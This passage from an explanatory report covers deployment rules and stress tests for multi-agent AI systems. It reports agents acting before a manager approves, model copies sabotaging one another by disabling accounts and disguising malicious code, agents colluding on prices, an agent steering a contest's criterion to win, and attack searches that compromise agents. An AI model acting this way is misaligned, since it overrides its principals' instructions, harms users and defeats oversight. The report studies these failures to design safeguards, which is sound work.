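| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible by itself, because when the other is off, it expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching its campaign. But if both are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 won't go back to waiting, because that would lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't choose at random, although each expected more when both were waiting.

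Each agent sees a risk that if it waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Neither agent is selfish or hostile to the manager. The example is a close call, since a single agent does only 0.01 better by waiting than by acting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure under several other ways of combining payoffs, so it doesn't depend on this budget split.

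### Can a different rule restore deference?

The two agents do wait if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. Whatever agent 2 does then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if payoffs add up and each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, both waiting is the only such equilibrium. In the advertising example, payoffs would add up if each campaign had its own budget and the campaigns didn't compete for the same customers.

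When payoffs don't simply add up, a designer can check how much each agent's action adds once the other has acted. If the other agent acts, an agent will wait only if this extra value passes the single-agent test. With the shared budget, agent 1 acts because it expects to add 0.38 and the limit is only 0.16. Even a small departure from simple addition can change an agent's decision. An agent that expects to gain 0.4 by acting waits when alone, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises its expected gain to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. An agent that expects to gain 0.2 would still wait with the same bonus, so there is more room for error when agents start well below the limit.

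Another change is to remove the option of acting alone. If software holds both campaigns until the manager responds, each agent can only wait or switch itself off, and the table shows that waiting is then better for each agent, whatever the other does. This works only if the software controls every route to a launch, and it means every launch must again wait for the manager.

Some groups of agents may need only reassurance that the others will wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence agents, which each receive 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to act. An agent does better by waiting if it believes the other will wait with a probability above one third, so a credible signal that the other is waiting could be enough to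 make it wait too. The same signal wouldn't help the advertising agents, because agent 1 gains by acting even if it is certain agent 2 will wait.

Designers could also try to shape what the agents believe. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) shows that, in particular cases, agents defer to the human if they have suitable beliefs about the game and the human's rationality. But a company may struggle to instill lasting beliefs of this kind in a language model whose answers change with the wording of its prompt.

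These results are theoretical and assume agents that calculate their payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues leave the design of better rules to future work. A tester could run the advertising example on language models, giving the same agents a shared budget in some runs and separate budgets in others, and count how often they launch without asking. Runs with one agent switched off would show whether each would have waited by itself.

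## What happens when agents compete for shared resources or markets?

The advertising agents in the off-switch game stopped waiting for their manager because the two campaigns shared one budget. Sharing a limited resource can also create conflict between agents when no human is involved. The classic example of this social dilemma is a fishery, which boats can empty by overfishing.

### Five agents and a lake

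Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned the fishery into a test for language models called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month goes like this:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The software carries out the catches and reveals them to everyone.
3. The agents talk.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake is dead.

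If five agents share 100 tons and each takes 10, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 by the start of the next month. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow back to only 50.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models on the lake and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of runs. This fell to 33% when a selfish newcomer joined an established group. Among the stronger models, overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the discussion.

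A one-sentence hint about what would happen if everyone took too much lengthened survival by four months on average. The researchers present the hint as a form of moral reasoning, but it also includes the sustainable limit, so the agents have less arithmetic to do. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the hint from its version of the game for a similar reason.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake test with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo passed every time, and so did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study hadn't covered. GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month because its five agents caught 20 tons each, emptying the lake before they had a chance to talk. With the hint, the same model lasted all 12 months. The order of events partly caused the failure, so a tester could check whether agents do better when they talk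 before the first catch.

The mix of models also affected whether the lake survived. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it died in the first month.

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the agents have to remove it. The arithmetic was the same, but most of the models that had failed in the lake version kept the house habitable. Passing in one scenario is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass in another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in a similar game with four agents, agents with equal power kept the shared pool near its maximum, while greater inequality of power led to earlier and more frequent collapse.

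### Voting on who has to leave

Newer models still have this problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version of the lake with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings is permanently eliminated. A full lake can supply 50 units per round and the five agents need 35, yet all five survived to the end in only 21 of 40 runs.

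Rehm then let the agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Success rose to 75%, although the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the laws barely helped, raising success from 0% to 2.5%.

The agents proposed laws that would have removed a member, but they almost never passed one if the ballot named who would go. To find out why, Rehm took a removal law from one of the runs and put two versions to a vote. One removed an agent at once, so the preview on the ballot named that agent. The other removed an agent in a later round, so the preview showed no effects. The first passed 8% of the time and the second 55%. Voters mostly understood the second version, since two-thirds of their explanations mentioned the removal. The information shown on a ballot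 is therefore also a deployment rule, and a tester should vary it along with the way votes are counted.

Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised success under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the agents reason at greater length. All the successes with extra reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven successes with a reserve kept all five members. Chen's loss-allocation game compared rules for choosing who bears a loss, but here the reserve mostly made that choice unnecessary.

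### A queue that rewards impatience

Anthropic reported several experiments on competition in August 2026, all with its own models. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The requests crowded the queue, but Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so it's unclear how much work the agents lost.

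Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to conformity among copies of one model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for their code branch. The queue's rules may also contribute, because if asking more often improves an agent's chances, every agent has a reason to flood the queue, whatever model it runs on. A tester could replace half the agents with ones running a different model and see whether the flood continues.

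Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on good practice, but that depends on the agents being willing to cooperate. A simpler rule would allow each agent one pending request and serve the agents in turn, so an agent would gain nothing by repeating a request.

Markets can reward speed in the same way. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents send them offers. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. The researchers reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. The order of the search results mattered much less to the leading models.

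Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. But customers lose little by taking the first of several similar offers, so the bias towards first offers doesn't show how much quality they give up. Another of their experiments shows that customers can lose a lot when their agents compare offers poorly. When the market returned 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

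A market could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. The researchers didn't test this, but Chupilkin's trading experiment suggests it could help at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better when a central system matched sealed bids than when offers arrived one at a time. The purchasing company could similarly have its manager agent collect three quotations before sending any to the reviewers.

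### Three agents, one codebase

In Anthropic's most serious experiment, three copies of a model had access to a server running a Python program. Each had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, so their goals were incompatible. Each started with no information about the other two. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

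| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a solution, which could include standing down |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

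The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it leaves out most of what happened during them. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. In a real company, a lockout of even a few minutes could interrupt a service that customers depend on. The three agents were also copies of one model, so the result may not apply to disputes between agents from different makers.

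Agents working on shared code can get in one another's way even when they have a common goal. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes or more, but few made it into the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem by mostly staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

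Anthropic compared models in the conflict over the server but kept the rules the same. All the agents could change one another's access, and nothing stopped two of them from rewriting the same program at once. A company could let only one agent at a time replace a running program, and could refer conflicting requests to a human. Running the 120 episodes again under those rules would show how much of the sabotage came from the agents and how much from the access they had.

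### The contest to settle it

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents invented their own rule. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase.

The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem fair but that Rust would probably win. It called a contest on measured performance "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions.

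A regret search like the one used for voting rules would miss this problem, because nobody has to misreport anything and every measurement in the contest can be accurate. The Rust agent gained its advantage earlier, by influencing what the contest would measure. A test of how easily the company's programmers could maintain the code might have produced a different winner.

The contest also left out the users who had given the agents their instructions. One of them may have wanted TypeScript for reasons unrelated to speed. Anthropic counts this kind of outcome as a truce, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and no human had decided whose request should win. A company that wants to let agents settle disputes this way could have someone neutral choose the criterion before the agents know which options are competing. It would also need a rule about which instructions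 an agent may bargain away.

### Sellers that match prices

Agents can also compete too little. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

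In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and two sellers charge $15. One can nearly double its profit by cutting its price to $14.99 and taking every customer. The other then has a reason to go lower, and the price falls towards $10. But if rivals match every cut as soon as they see it, a cut wins no customers, and $15 can last. A public board makes this easier, because every seller sees a cut immediately.

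Matching prices are therefore ambiguous evidence of collusion. Sellers that compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, but those prices are close to $10. When sellers matched prices without a private channel, Anthropic called it collusion, but it doesn't publish the prices, which would show whether the sellers were colluding or competing.

The purchasing company's price reviewer would not protect it against sellers who raise their prices together, because the reviewer compares each quotation with market prices, and the inflated quotations would look normal. A tester could give the reviewer a set of identical, inflated quotations along with evidence of what the goods cost to make, and see whether it detects the inflation.

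### A regulator made of software

In a simulated market with two firms and two products, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that penalties curbed collusion better than a written ban. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other.

Two competing firms can both earn more if each makes only the product it can make more cheaply. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, the other firm has the opposite costs, and each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms make of it. If both firms make both products, then in equilibrium each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it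 makes 60 units, sells them for $70 each and earns $1,800 a round.

Penalties can remove this advantage. The paper gives a sufficient condition:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and S is the expected size of the penalty. In the example, the extra profit is $356 a round. The lowest fine in the experiment is 35% of a round's profit, or $630 here, so it deters a calculating firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A fine of 75% would work with a chance of 26%.

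The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs each:

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The average level of collusion fell with penalties in all six combinations of models, though nearly a quarter of those runs still showed strong or severe collusion. The researchers fixed the penalties before they collected these results. Firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the written ban than with no rules.

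Two ordinary programs enforced the rules. One looked for suspicious patterns in the public market data, and the other issued warnings, then fines, then a temporary suspension from the market. Neither used a language model, so a firm couldn't persuade them to drop a fine. The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough. The programs imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rules, partly because the firms colluded less and partly because of the fines.

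A firm could still manipulate such a regulator by learning what it measures. The study and the regulator both look for collusion in how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product. The regulator also advises firms under review to diversify. Two firms could follow that advice and make equal amounts of both products while keeping total output low and prices high, and the study's main measure would count this as competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

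The notices also gave the firms more information than the written ban did, including their current status and how to recover from a penalty. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the information.

### Agents that report one another

A program can enforce a rule only if public data reveal the violation. For behaviour that is harder to measure, such as misleading advertising, a system might rely on reports from other agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings, where agents competed to market products, to win chatbot users, or to catch fish in a lake (a setting based on GovSim). Half the agents in each group were bad actors. The researchers made some of them by training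 a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to any of the settings.

Under the simplest rule, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The bad agents soon used this rule against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, even though nobody had trained or told these bad agents to file false reports. In the lake setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest, since removing any rival wins customers, but in the lake an agent gains most by removing those that overfish.

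They then tried four other rules. The table shows the results for the specially trained bad agents. A score of 1 means a rule does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean it is better at removing violators while sparing the rest.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
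| As above, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing any agent that files a rejected report worked well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake. In the chatbot setting, it did worse than chance.

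The last two rules give each reporter a reputation between 0 and 1. In the simpler version,

reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' reputations add up to at least 0.67, so an agent with a poor record can't trigger a check alone. A dishonest agent can exploit the reputation formula by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation is still 0.52.

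The stricter version penalizes each false report more than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports now has a reputation of 0.07. An agent with nine valid reports and one false report keeps 0.73. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. In 8 of the 12, it also used less computation than checking every report, but in the worst case it used 71% more.

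The growing penalties could cause trouble in a long-running system. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten would have a reputation of only 0.36 after 100 reports, and could no longer trigger a check by itself. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, which is too short to show this. Letting old mistakes expire would help, but it would also let dishonest agents recover their reputations.

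Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the model that checks the reports, and their experiments don't test this. They also fixed each group's membership at the start. If an agent with a ruined reputation could rejoin under a new name, its reputation would return to 0.67, so a reporting rule needs the same protection against duplicate identities as a vote does.

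## How is a stress test of deployment rules built and run?

As Ye and Steinhardt's reporting rules showed, a repair can cause a new problem, so a stress test has to examine a repaired rule as thoroughly as the original. It can follow six steps:

1. List the deployment rules, and note whether code enforces each one or a prompt only states it.
2. Write down what must never happen and what must eventually happen.
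3. Choose the adversaries and faults to test against.
4. Run the system under its current rules for a baseline, first without the faults and then with them.
5. Change one rule and repeat the same runs.
6. If the change helps, keep it and retest every requirement, including those the system had already met.

### Taking the purchasing system through the steps

The company's list should include the $10,000 limit, but also practices that people don't usually think of as rules. For example, the manager updates the ledger only at the end of the day, which affects how much the departments can spend.

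The company's safety requirements might be that it never buys from a seller nobody has checked, never exceeds the quarter's budget, and never places an order above $10,000 without the finance officer's approval. For liveness, every request should get a decision within two working days, and a department with a genuine need should be able to get its goods.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, recommend reporting such judgments separately. In one of their examples, a travel agent books the correct trip without the required approval. A single average score could hide the missing approval if the booking was cheap and quick.

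The company can use one case from each source of failure as an adversary: a seller with forged papers, a supplier reviewer that favours one seller, a reviewer that abstains to protect its score, and four honest departments that ask for machines on the same morning. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt list further threats that fit this system, such as a reviewer that inherits the right to spend money and a manager that goes ahead despite the reviewers' objections.

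Suppose the company replays 500 old orders and removes the seller's registration papers from 50 of them. Some of the 50 pass with one yes vote and two abstentions. Requiring two yes votes still lets some unchecked sellers through, so the company requires a yes from the supplier reviewer and at least one other reviewer, then repeats the runs. No unchecked seller passes now, but the rule also blocks genuine new sellers that forgot their papers, so a department may never receive its goods.

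The company could send these cases to the finance officer, but they would lengthen her queue and might cause her to miss the two-day limit on busy days. She would avoid most of the extra work if the manager first asked the seller for the missing papers. Retesting only the original failure would not have shown the need for this last change.

### Model checking

Replaying old orders tests only the sequences of events that happen to occur. A model checker is a program that checks every state a simplified description of a system can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there.

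The budget rule shows why this helps. Suppose the company has already told the manager to update the ledger immediately after each order. The ledger holds $15,000, and departments A and B each request a $9,000 machine. For each request, the budget reviewer checks the ledger, then the manager places the order and subtracts its cost. These four steps can run in six sequences. In two of them, the system finishes one request before it checks the other, and the second check correctly fails. In the other four, both checks happen before either order is placed, so both pass and the company spends $18,000.

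With $30,000 and four such requests, there are 2,520 sequences, and the company overspends in 2,160 of them. The company can prevent this by checking the ledger and reserving the money in a single step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same solution for an agent that may buy one item but delegates to two buyers, each allowed to buy one. Once the first buyer reserves the purchase, the second can't buy anything.

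In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied model checking to protocols for 48 tasks, such as seven agents writing a survey paper together. Claude Opus 4.6 designed each protocol, and the checker tested it for deadlocks (in which agents wait for one another forever), for two agents using an exclusive resource at the same time, and for anything left unfinished at the end. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt. The model repaired the other 18 using the sequences the checker printed, and none needed more than four repairs.

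Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In one common pattern, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the number of messages it expected, while another agent was still retrying a failed step and had one more message to send. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, yet no final check took longer than a minute.

The researchers then ran agents on 15 of the tasks, with and without the repairs. The repairs cut the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock (endless activity without progress) from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some runs still got stuck because the software only stopped agents from using the wrong channels and resources, and didn't enforce the order of the steps. That order was in the prompts, but agents sometimes departed from it, and a proof about a protocol applies to real agents only to the extent that they are made to follow it.

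Strict enforcement can keep agents from finishing their work. In a larger comparison, deadlock or livelock occurred in 4.5% of runs when a stricter program handled all the coordination, compared with 8.8% under lighter monitoring. But agents completed every objective in only 44.7% of runs under the stricter program, compared with 81.5% under lighter monitoring, because they couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

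Xia and colleagues checked that forbidden events never happen, but not that required events eventually do, because some legitimate protocols have no guaranteed end, such as one that lets a reviewer reject a draft any number of times. When a model was too large to check, they simplified it, which sometimes removed behaviour the task needed. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) instead write the protocol in a language from which software generates programs that can't deadlock. Neither method can show whether a reviewer will believe a forged certificate, because both leave the language models' judgment out of the description.

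### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, such as dropping a message, to see how it affects the whole system. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web shopping and programming. Their software intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed, shortened or altered them, or replaced them with old ones.

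Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. The final answer was wrong less often than that, because a run could also fail for lacking the right supporting evidence. One failed run had a correct answer.

The study is more informative about which failures go unnoticed. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the message carrying the evidence was lost or late. In the purchasing system, a reviewer that never receives a file will probably keep waiting until someone notices, but a file missing its second page may look complete.

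The arrangement of the agents affected success much more than the choice of model. Groups succeeded in 53.0% of runs with injected faults when the agent making the decision also received the evidence by a second route, and in about 3% under the two other arrangements. Switching to the two-route arrangement turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%. But the faults usually left the second route intact, so this advantage was partly due to the test's design. When the researchers damaged both routes in a smaller experiment, all 18 runs failed.

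They also compared two protections. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 67.9% of the failures in one set of runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. A company that tested only for lost messages might install the first protection and remain exposed to incomplete messages.

A short delay in one message can slow a whole run by much more than the delay itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) added one second to a single message in ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. In a simple system with two agents, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

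Revoked permissions need their own test because an agent can still find them in its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined five agent memory systems after marking some of the stored facts as revoked. None withheld the revoked facts in every case, and agents acted on revoked policies even when the prompt forbade it. Querying the same store again didn't help, since it could return the same revoked fact. The purchasing company could therefore test withdrawn approvals by leaving the old note in the shared memory. Reid and colleagues add that a withdrawal should interrupt agents already at work, so a check at the start of the task isn't enough.

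Testers can choose faults from records of real incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on incidents in 1,774 software projects that connect agents to tools through MCP. It also distinguishes permanent, temporary, and intermittent faults, because retrying helps only if the fault clears. To compare two rules fairly, testers should expose both to the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by reusing one set of random seeds, the numbers that determine which faults occur.

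### Searching for harmful designs

The tester has to think of a fault before injecting it. An automated search can instead generate many designs or attacks, score them, and build on the ones with the most interesting results.

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) uses a search modelled on evolution, starting with seven ways of organising calls to a language model, such as a debate or a division into roles. A second model rewrites or combines them as code. Each new design gets one score for ability and another for how safely it answers questions meant to provoke harmful replies. The search groups similar designs, keeps those that no other design in the group beats on both scores, and uses them as parents for the next generation.

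In its "blue" mode, the search looked for designs that were both capable and safe. Rosser and Foerster report that safety scores rose by an average of 79.4% over three searches. The safest starting design scored 40.8%. Two searches roughly doubled that, to 86.0% and 84.4%, while the third reached only 49.2%. However, the design that scored 86.0% for safety was less capable than six of the seven starting designs, as measured by its reading test.

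Another design scored 95.2% for safety, largely by refusing to answer. The researchers caught this because they also tested helpfulness, and the design scored far below the starting designs. The purchasing company would have the same problem if it searched for rules that stop bad orders without counting the good orders they also stop.

In "red" mode, the search rewarded designs for both ability and unsafe answers. The model that wrote the designs had no instruction to make them unsafe, so this imitates a company that unknowingly optimises for the wrong thing. The red search ran for half as many generations as the blue searches, and its most harmful design gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time. The evidence is weak for Rosser and Foerster's conclusion that unsafe designs are easier to find, because one of the starting designs already gave unsafe answers 76.8% of the time and the margins of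 error overlap. The models are also from 2024, and the safety test consisted of questions and did not cover actions such as spending money.

A company could use the same kind of search to vary how many yes votes an order needs, how abstentions count, and who reviews first. It should keep the safeguards where the search can't edit them, as *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends, since a search may otherwise improve its score by removing them. The best of many designs also scores well partly by luck, so the company should retest it on orders the search hasn't used.

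### Finding the agents that matter most

Testers can also use automated search to look for groups of agents that could do serious harm if an attacker controlled them. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides responsibility for a group's result among its members. To calculate it, the tester adds the members one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages each member's effect over every order in which they could join.

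The repaired purchasing rule, for example, requires approval from the supplier reviewer and at least one other reviewer. The tester submits a bad order that all three reviewers would reject if honest, then makes them dishonest one by one. The table shows which reviewer's becoming dishonest lets the order through.

| Order in which reviewers become dishonest | Reviewer that tips the vote |
|---|---|
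| Supplier, price, budget | Price |
| Supplier, budget, price | Budget |
| Price, supplier, budget | Supplier |
| Price, budget, supplier | Supplier |
| Budget, supplier, price | Supplier |
| Budget, price, supplier | Supplier |

The supplier reviewer decides the vote in four of the six cases, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or about 0.67. The other two reviewers have values of 1/6 each. The company should therefore protect the supplier reviewer first, perhaps by having a second agent on another model repeat its check. These values depend on the purchase being reviewed. If a fake seller offers a very good price and the goods fit the budget, the two honest reviewers vote yes, and a dishonest supplier reviewer can let the purchase through alone, which makes its value 1 and the other two values 0.

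Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MASTRIKE*, applied this measure to simulated hierarchies of agents in finance, software engineering and customer relations. The result to be divided was the attack success rate, which is how often the system carried out a forbidden action when a particular set of agents was dishonest. Six agents could be dishonest in the finance hierarchy, and the researchers tested all 64 possible sets. Twenty agents would make more than a million possible sets, so the researchers tested a sample for larger systems.

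Only a few agents had much influence on safety, and which ones did varied by task. An agent that looked up transactions was critical for payments but mattered little in other tasks. Two agents that were each important could also have little more effect together than one had alone, so a tester has to examine pairs as well as individual agents.

MASTRIKE uses these values to choose which agents to treat as compromised, then revises its attack after each failure. With two compromised agents, it succeeded in 61.8% of attempts against systems running on Claude Opus 4.7. Three of the four older methods never succeeded against the same systems, and the fourth succeeded 1% of the time. A company that tested its system with only the older methods might have concluded that it was safe.

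The methods also differed in how they wrote and revised their attacks, so this comparison doesn't show how much the Shapley values contributed. Low attack rates in customer relations may not mean those systems were safer, since they also failed at many legitimate tasks there.

### Raising realism and exposure in stages

A test in a simulator is cheap and harmless, but simulated sellers and employees may behave unlike real ones. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend starting there and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do, moving on only when the evidence supports it. The purchasing company could use four stages:

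1. Invented orders and sellers, with no connection to real accounts.
2. Last quarter's real orders, replayed.
3. Shadow mode, in which the agents vote on today's requests but employees still make the decisions.
4. Real orders of up to $500 from one department, with a higher limit and more departments later.

Each stage can reveal something the previous one couldn't. Old orders contain untidy documents that nobody would think to invent. Shadow mode shows how many requests arrive at once. Employees and sellers can react to the agents' decisions only in the last stage, for example by splitting a purchase to stay under a limit.

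The tester also has to decide who plays the finance officer. Wang and colleagues list four options: a real person, a replay of past decisions, a simple script, or another AI agent. A script that approves every order within a minute would hide both the queue and the officer's mistakes. They recommend checking a simulated person against real behaviour, or reporting how the results change with a different substitute. Their method, which also covers the move from software to physical equipment, is a proposal they haven't yet tested on a working system.

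Xia and colleagues measured how agents perform as conditions get harder in a simulator. With the researchers' monitoring software, agents met an average of 94.8% of a task's objectives without faults and 84.5% when the researchers injected two faults. On the hardest tasks with two faults, the average was 75.0%. On easy tasks without faults it was 97.1%, so a company that tested only those would have overestimated how well the agents perform in harder conditions.

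### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the company tests 300 orders and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n runs produce no failures, the tester gets a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by finding the rate p that would give a 5% chance of that result. For 300 runs, p is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A quick approximation of the bound is 3 ÷ n.

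| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The company should base the number of runs on how much harm it can accept. If it can tolerate no more than 100 bad orders in 100,000, it needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

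Comparing two rules also takes many runs. The company needs about 435 orders under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a repair cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Testing both rules on the same orders and faults can reduce that number.

All these figures are valid only if the runs are independent. Agents on the same model violate this condition because they tend to fail on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". Suppose that in the 300 runs, reviewers see 30 forged certificates ten times each and always react to a given certificate in the same way. The company then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%. If the ten reactions to each certificate instead have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction gives the equivalent of about 55 independent runs and a bound of about 5.3%. Testing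 new certificates therefore adds more information than repeating old ones. Zhou and colleagues accounted for the similarity between repeated runs in their margins of error by grouping all runs of the same task.

The bound applies only to orders like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. If 1% of possible forgeries fool the reviewers and sellers choose forgeries at random, about 1% will succeed. But an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time. More random runs don't fix this, so the company also has to test the system against a capable attacker who can adapt to it. The company should report how much effort the attacker needed to succeed separately from the failure rate in ordinary use.

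### From test results to a safety case

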